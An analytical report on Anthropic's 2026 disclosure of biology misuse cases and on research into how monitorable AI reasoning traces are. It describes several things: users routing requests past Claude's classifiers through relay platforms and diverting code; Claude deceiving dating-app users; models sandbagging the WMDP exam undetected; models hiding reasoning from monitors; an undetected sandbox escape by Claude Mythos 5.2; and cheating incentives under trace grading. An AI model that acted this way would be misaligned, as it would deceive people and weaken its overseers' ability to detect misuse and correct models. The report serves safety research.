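Open models also limit how much a monitor on a closed model can achieve. If a downloaded model can supply B just as well, blocking B elsewhere does little to stop an attacker. The monitor matters most for the parts that only the strongest closed models can provide, and only until open models catch up. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models had historically lagged closed ones by six months or more, and that the gap was closing.

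## Anthropic's five biology cases of 2026

The researchers who ran those experiments knew which requests were harmful because they had written or labelled them, but a company monitoring real users often can't find out which ones are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic could not establish what the research was for in any of the five.

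The cases come from a wider account of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, which also covers hacking, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, along with most technical details. It describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm. They used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

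### Two projects to alter viruses

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which can cause severe pain for months, so that it would spread more easily and evade the immune system. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

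The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but the subject and the institution together worried Anthropic enough to investigate further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve covert access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers knew the classifiers frustrated these customers, so they used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

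Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that diverted biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer had presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. A request for that code would probably have contained little for a biology monitor to flag.

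Claude also helped edit the chikungunya project's later research documents, which emphasised the functions that the altered virus had lost rather than those it had gained. Anthropic doesn't say whether the experiments had changed or only the wording. Anthropic didn't block this later editing, although Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes an NBC News report that it blocked all the researchers' attempts. The report is accurate about the original application.

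Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who was studying how a highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals and causes disease beyond the respiratory tract. The researcher hid by using American servers and an anonymous email address, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Claude helped to plan studies, analyse data, prioritise experiments and edit the results. The plan, which was at a very early stage, included giving the virus mutations associated with airborne spread. Labels in the data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus.

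All these conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic considers the uplift limited and mostly clerical, and credits its classifiers with keeping the researcher away from better models. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report that the researcher tried a stronger model and was blocked, and people also choose small models because they are cheap. Either way, the researcher spent several weeks working on a potential pandemic virus with models that had fewer safeguards.

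### Three projects that the classifiers allowed

The third case was a grant application from a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox and mpox. The user reached Claude through a reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application, including its central hypothesis, experimental design, doses, statistics and backup plans.

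The classifier didn't block this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is useful for weakening it, but equally for preserving or strengthening that ability. Some press accounts left out the stated aim. For example, *Anthropic report*, by the physician Céline Gounder (2026), describes the project as an attempt to make the viruses better at evading immune defences.

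Fable 5's stricter safeguards might not have changed the outcome, because in Anthropic's apps they pass virology questions to Opus 5, the model that wrote this application. The fallback does keep the user from getting an answer from Fable 5, which is more capable and which Anthropic says could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and software for optimising them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis. Information the researcher shared with Claude showed that the state supported the work.

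The other researcher used Claude to redesign various toxins by computer for a national research programme. The work also covered a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to describe the toxin and the viral protein only vaguely.

Anthropic's classifier hardly interfered with either toxin project. It is meant to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the users in these projects were experts designing new molecules. The classifier blocked requests in only one of the five cases, although the subheading of Gounder's article says that Anthropic blocked "five concerning chats". In the other four, Anthropic banned the users' accounts after Claude had helped them.

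### How Anthropic found them

| Research | What brought it to light | Known duration | Biology classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | A classifier block, then an investigation | Not stated | Blocked the application |
| Bird flu | Not stated | Several weeks | Didn't prevent the work on weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses | Not stated | About an hour | Allowed the application |
| Venom atlas | Not stated | Not stated | Largely allowed the work |
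| Toxin redesign | Not stated | Not stated, but long enough for quarterly reports | Largely allowed the work |

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four general sources of leads: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Any of these sources could have exposed the other four projects. Investigators may have found the orthopoxvirus account because it shared internet connections with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic banned both toxin researchers in May for breaking its rule on supported countries, so location checks may have exposed them.

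For the toxin projects, the rule on countries also meant that Anthropic didn't have to decide whether the research itself was acceptable. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule, and the classifier would still have allowed most of the requests.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. The five cases were therefore not the only ones worth examining, but a search limited to these institutions can't show how often Claude's users in general do such work.

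To Anthropic's knowledge, no other company has publicly shared evidence that people may have misused its platform to develop biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls the disclosure the industry's first known admission of this kind. The Next Web reported on ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons, but that is a news story, not a set of case studies by OpenAI. The company whose model received the chikungunya platform's diverted requests may also have relevant records, unless the platform ran that model itself.

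### Reasoning traces in the investigations

Anthropic doesn't mention reasoning traces in its account of the five biology cases. It attributes the first discovery to a classifier but doesn't say whether that classifier reads Claude's thinking or what Anthropic's investigators read afterwards.

Traces do appear in an unrelated case from the same publication. A company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. The deception and the way the apps made money weren't visible in any single conversation. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised harm in its reasoning, including where a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character. The case shows that Anthropic's investigators can sometimes read traces and find concerns that the answers leave out. But these concerns arose from what users had said in the conversation,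 and a trace can reveal much less when the important facts are outside it.

Reading traces would probably not have changed the outcome of the biology cases. The classifier caught the chikungunya application with no reported help from traces. The bird flu researcher discussed the dangerous work at length, so a monitor had plenty to flag in the messages. In the other three cases, the policy allowed the work. Claude's reasoning might have included a remark that hiding a toxin's identity in a progress report was odd, but the instruction to hide it was already in the user's messages.

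### What text can't settle

A monitor reading a conversation can recognise a dangerous virus, distinguish a general explanation from an experimental plan, and check both against a written policy. It can also notice an affiliation when the user mentions one, as the chikungunya applicants did. But it can't confirm that the institution employs the user, that a safety committee has approved the experiment or that a laboratory has suitable containment, because a false claim about any of these can look the same as a true one.

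Even a confirmed affiliation may not show whether a project belongs to a weapons programme. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens in these cases are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Military institutes also study infectious diseases to protect their troops. To decide, he would examine the researcher's publications and interests, the institution's links, the funding, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme, almost none of which appears in a chat.

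Covert access is weak evidence as well. Koblentz notes that it could reflect the secrecy of a weapons programme, or just scientists who want the best available tools for their careers. A simple calculation shows the problem:

odds after = odds before × P(evasion | weapons work) / P(evasion | civilian work).

Every scientist who uses Claude from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to get around the restriction. The probability of doing so is therefore 1 for both weapons work and civilian work, and it doesn't change the odds between them. Asking for vague descriptions of a toxin is probably better evidence of weapons work, because most scientists have no need to do so, though a civilian researcher may want to protect unpublished results or may have instructions from a funder.

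The user may not know the purpose of the work either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. An honest scientist in such a programme would describe the research to Claude as they understood it, so neither the conversation nor the reasoning trace would reveal its real purpose.

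Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, supported by information about accounts and institutions. It also wants to retain enough data to investigate misuse. The chikungunya platform illustrates the need for this data, since its users reached Claude through a service that kept none and continued to do so after the bans. Vetting can confirm who someone is and where they work, but it would not reliably have exposed Biopreparat, whose scientists worked at real institutions and believed what they said about their research.

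### Proof of danger, or of working safeguards?

*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story by Dustin Volz, quotes two specialists who read Anthropic's account before its release and saw it as a serious warning. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, and wants to restrict models with these abilities to trusted researchers. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the account as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking AI's help.

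Both go further than the evidence Anthropic has published. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. Koblentz thinks it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. Another specialist, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought they could involve legitimate scientists seeking the same help their American and European colleagues already have.

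David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is more optimistic. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he says he is most encouraged that Anthropic detected the attempts, disrupted them and used them to improve its safeguards. He considers the risks manageable if safeguards keep pace with the technology. The cases are stronger evidence of detection than of disruption, since the chikungunya platform's operator was back within days. They also can't show how many similar projects Anthropic missed.

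Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, thinks the important question is what the AI could and couldn't help a person do, and that neither alarm nor reassurance answers it. He wants governments to agree in advance on the signs that should prompt action. One would be evidence that someone without advanced expertise had used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required an expert's judgement. Another would be someone ordering a dangerous AI-designed sequence from a DNA supplier. Anthropic reports neither, and the users in its cases were already scientists.

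That also limits what the cases can show about the threat of AI making weapons work easier for less-skilled people and states. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who called this AI's chief threat.

### Gaps in the law and in DNA screening

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching the attempts and publishing them. But in the same LinkedIn post, which Gounder quotes, he warned that these efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for serious biological risks. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, made a similar complaint and called on Congress to ban the use of AI to create biological weapons.

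Specialists also want stronger checks at companies that make DNA to order, because a person with a digital design still needs physical material. IFP, a US think tank, points out that these companies see both what a customer wants and who the customer is. They can therefore check the sequence and the buyer together, whereas an AI company often sees only the request.

In the United States, this screening isn't mandatory across the whole private market, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. In June 2026, Christine Wormuth, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's president, signed an open letter asking policymakers to make it mandatory. She also suggests combining it with other safeguards at several points in the research process. Panjabi notes that a bipartisan Senate bill to expand screening hasn't advanced since January.

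Mandatory screening would probably do more to stop a novice than to stop the laboratories in Anthropic's cases. A novice might have to order the necessary material, while the bird flu group probably already had its virus and the orthopoxvirus applicants described having access to high-containment facilities. American rules would also do little to restrict laboratories abroad, which could order from suppliers outside the United States. The US policy described in Think Global Health's *Biosecurity Blind Spots and Kenya's Carbon Market* (2026) is similarly limited, because it ends federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research but doesn't stop other governments from funding it.

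## Whether reasoning traces stay readable

A monitor can use a trace to spot a suspicious request only if the model writes its suspicion down. OpenAI's tests showed little overall change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in how much the traces revealed. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, writes shorter traces that reveal less, and it has much more control over what they contain.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The reasoning trace is one part of that evidence, and OpenAI measures its contribution separately.

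### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's tests build on a suite that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The model under test performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. OpenAI then checks the monitor's answer against a known result. There are three kinds of test.

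- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the model's answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats to pass a test.

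The score, called g-mean², combines the true positive rate (recall) with the true negative rate, which is the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and a monitor that correctly classifies 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases scores 0.81. Unlike precision, the score doesn't depend on how common positive cases are, so it is useful for comparing models. But it is a poor guide to the number of false flags in practice. A true negative rate of 90% would produce about 100,000 false flags in the hypothetical service with a million conversations.

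In these tests, OpenAI found that its monitor did better on GPT-5.6 Sol with the reasoning trace than without it. The UK AI Security Institute also found that monitors that read Sol's reasoning were much more reliable than those that saw only its actions. Sol's traces were about as monitorable overall as GPT-5.5's, although OpenAI found gains on some tests and losses on others. Some of these differences are based on very few cases. In one test, each of Sol's scores came from only two to five positive examples.

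### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Astra's traces were less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, more of which were empty or nearly empty. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test. The overall gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, so monitoring probably suffers most on questions that Astra finds easy.

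On two tests, Astra's traces remained less informative even when they were long. One test covered coding agents that destroy a user's work. In the other, a patient asked a health question and offered an opinion about the diagnosis. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like an independent medical reason, so the monitor had trouble detecting the patient's influence.

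On the same health test, though, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so they contained some of the evidence missing from the trace. Astra also scored higher than Sol overall when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI doesn't treat all of this as real progress, because Astra scored better on one test by being worse at concealing a violation, and on others because the monitor had misjudged Sol.

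These gains didn't make up for the weaker traces. A monitor that read everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, but still did substantially better than one that read only actions and outputs.

The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed way than Sol or GPT-5.5 and more often uses phrases whose meaning is unclear, which may also make its traces harder to follow. Its raw reasoning is still generally understandable. The institute has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of a long task, where a monitor would look for a request that builds up gradually.

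### What a controllability score means

A model could also make its trace less informative on purpose. To gauge this ability, OpenAI measures controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its own trace. The test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a standard benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters.

The table gives the share of traces that followed the instruction. OpenAI's figures cover traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, and the UK AI Security Institute's come from a separate test.

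| Model | OpenAI's test | UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% |

Astra did what the instruction asked in 60.9% of traces in this length range. Those traces aren't necessarily misleading, since a trace in lowercase can be just as informative as any other. OpenAI treats the score as an early warning, because a model that can change its trace in harmless ways might also be able to remove the information a monitor needs.

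OpenAI compares traces of similar length because long traces are harder to control. In an earlier test with more sets of questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction in only 1.3% of traces around 5,000 tokens long. Comparing traces of similar length still isn't perfectly fair, because Astra normally writes less than Sol, so its 750-to-1,250-token traces may come from harder questions. But this is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference, especially since Astra also did much better on the institute's test.

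How well a model can control its trace also depends on the kind of instruction. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, compared eight control tasks across twelve models. Six tasks required the model to add something to its trace or change its style, and two required it to leave something out. Models that were good at one of the six tended to be good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.61. Performance on the two omission tasks was also correlated, at 0.74. But the average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so a model that is good at adding to or restyling its trace isn't necessarily good at leaving things out.

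Models better at adding or restyling text mostly had more monitorable traces, while those better at leaving things out often had less monitorable ones. Twelve models are too few to establish this firmly, but Van Deventer and colleagues make a good case for reporting omission separately, because a single average can hide the ability that matters most. OpenAI reports that Astra's scores rose on all eight types of instruction in the company's own suite, so its higher overall score doesn't come only from better formatting. GPT-6 Sol's increase was smaller and less consistent.

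In March 2026, these scores were reassuring. OpenAI reported that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their traces even when told that a monitor was reading them. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that low controllability doesn't by itself guarantee high monitorability. A model with no control over its trace may still leave out a step it didn't need to write.

### Hidden messages and missing reasoning

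A model could hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text, a practice known as steganography. OpenAI saw no evidence of this in Astra. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a maths problem while doing a programming task. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it couldn't solve them without writing out some reasoning. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that read everything always detected the hidden work. GPT-6 Sol also failed to hide this kind of work.

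This is good evidence about long calculations, but the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant maths, which would be harder for a general monitor to detect.

The larger concern is reasoning that doesn't appear in the trace at all. The UK AI Security Institute tested how difficult a maths problem models can solve without writing out any steps, measuring difficulty by how long the problem would take a person. Sol had a 50% success rate on problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes. Astra had the same success rate on problems that take about 30.9 minutes, more than eight times as long. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its estimate.

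OpenAI tested whether monitors would catch a model deliberately doing badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice exam that tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform, and the models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning trace caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Merely telling Astra about the monitor made no clear difference on this exam, but in a separate hacking test it made Astra write less and become harder to detect.

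In that hacking test, a monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught every case, because the actions were plainly incriminating. But a wrong exam answer looks the same whether the model gave it on purpose or by mistake, so even monitors that read everything can't be relied on to detect deliberate underperformance. On the WMDP exam, the first layer of OpenAI's production misalignment monitor caught almost none of it in either model.

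### Other developers and newer tests

In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Loss of Oversight* that they expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless developers and governments intervened. They drew on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

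Their findings cover models from more than one company. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without written steps, Astra could do maths with a difficulty of about 40 minutes, while no earlier model tested had exceeded about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, but had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The omission tests all explicitly told the models to leave content out, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

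In a different test, the institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute's most recent model, which it identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

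The 45% figure excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, which made up 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of the runs there ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

The monitor never read Claude's traces, so this result doesn't show that they have become less informative. If anything, it strengthens the case for reading traces, since it suggests that monitors restricted to actions are becoming less effective on some models. OpenAI found the opposite for Astra, whose actions were easier to interpret than Sol's. This contrast may reflect a difference between the two companies' models, but their tests also differed.

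### How training can make a trace less informative

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also scores the trace, the model can learn to write traces that score better without changing what it does.

Suppose a model earns 1 point when its code passes a test and loses 1 point when its trace mentions cheating.

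| What the model does | Average score with the penalty | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and succeeds 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and mentions it in the trace | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats and doesn't mention it | 1 | 1 |

A developer may penalize reasoning traces that mention cheating in order to discourage it, but the model then earns the most reward by cheating without mentioning it. Without the penalty, the model still learns to cheat but gains nothing by hiding it, so a monitor is more likely to catch it. It is safer to improve the test so that cheating fails, without penalizing what the model writes in its trace.

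Developers who work on biology and chemistry safeguards may also be tempted to train models to keep hazardous detail out of their traces. Li, Hou and colleagues found such detail in traces that ended in safe answers and counted it as a safety failure. It is one for an open-weight model, because users can read the full trace. But training a model to keep its traces clean might also teach it to stop writing down its doubts about a request. OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason to take that risk because they don't show users the raw traces.

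OpenAI says it aims not to grade reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, but it has accidentally done so for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, though not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure from such grading would make traces less informative.

Avoiding this pressure wasn't enough to protect Astra's traces. OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of traces, yet Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. The rise coincided with Astra's growing ability to perform tasks without a trace. Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth", which Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes as a technique that allows reasoning outside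 the usual sequence. However, OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture don't explain the rise in controllability.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a broader study published in November, found that models could do more without a reasoning trace when their initial training had made them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both controllability and performance without a trace imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

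*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes how a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a computer can check, can make reasoning easier to monitor even when nobody is aiming for that. Whether reinforcement learning makes monitoring easier or harder may therefore depend on the model and the details of its training.

OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future models. It is also looking at probes on activations and at training that encourages monitorable reasoning without rewarding concealment. It says it won't accept a further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models stay aligned in unfamiliar situations. It hasn't specified the limit. Korbak and colleagues called trace monitoring a fragile opportunity in 2025, and Astra is the clearest sign so far that it is fragile.

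### What carries over to biology and chemistry

Most of these tests measure whether a monitor can catch a model that misbehaves. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is also about agents that don't act as their developers intend. A user who wants help with a pathogen poses a different problem, and some of the findings apply to it better than others.

The finding that Astra writes shorter traces with less content probably applies to biology and chemistry too, because it seems to reflect how the model reasons in general and many laboratory questions need little more than recall. However, researchers have mainly used maths to measure how much Astra can do without a trace, and nobody has published an equivalent figure for biology or chemistry.

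A monitor that reads answers loses less if reasoning traces become uninformative. A person who wants laboratory advice has to be able to understand the answer, so openly dangerous help should stay visible to the monitor. Sabotage is different because an agent can succeed even if nobody reads its output. Uninformative traces matter more when the answer looks harmless, because doubts about the user expressed in the trace might then be the only additional evidence.

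The health test is the closest match to that situation because it measures whether a trace shows how a user's statement affected the model. A false account of a vaccine project might influence Astra much as the patient's opinion did. If so, the decision to help could appear in the trace as an ordinary scientific judgement, with no sign that it depended on the user's story. The analogy is limited because the patient's opinion was about a diagnosis, and the test involved neither deception nor hazardous knowledge.

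Controllability may bear more directly on misuse than most of the other measurements, because the instructions in the test come from the user. If users could control what a model writes in its trace about their own requests, that would be a serious weakness. But a misuse monitor normally reads the user's messages too, and an instruction about the trace would be conspicuous next to a question about a pathogen. OpenAI's sabotage tests are harder for the monitor in this respect, because OpenAI removed the secret instructions before giving it the record. The published controllability tests use ordinary exam questions, so it is unknown whether Astra would follow such an instruction in a request it had reason to distrust.

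OpenAI acknowledges that its results on Astra evading monitors come largely from tests where it asked the model to hide something. These tests provide little evidence about misuse by users, because a model that believes a user's cover story has nothing to hide.

The WMDP result also matters because developers use knowledge tests to decide how strong a model's biology safeguards should be. A model that deliberately did badly could receive weaker safeguards than it needs. For Astra, this would matter mainly at OpenAI's Critical threshold, since the company already applies its High safeguards. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra underperforms on biology tests without being told to.

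The absence of hidden messages is mildly encouraging for monitoring long design problems. If a biological project requires thousands of tokens of reasoning, a monitor should find some of it in the trace. The monitor would still have to recognise that the work was dangerous, which is harder than spotting maths in a programming task.

The main open question is whether the decline in monitorability extends to the evidence that a misuse monitor needs. To answer it, researchers could adapt the intervention tests by giving Sol and Astra the same dual-use question many times, changing only what the user says about their employer or purpose. Where the change affected a model's answer, they could check whether a monitor could detect that effect from the trace, and then compare the results for the two models.
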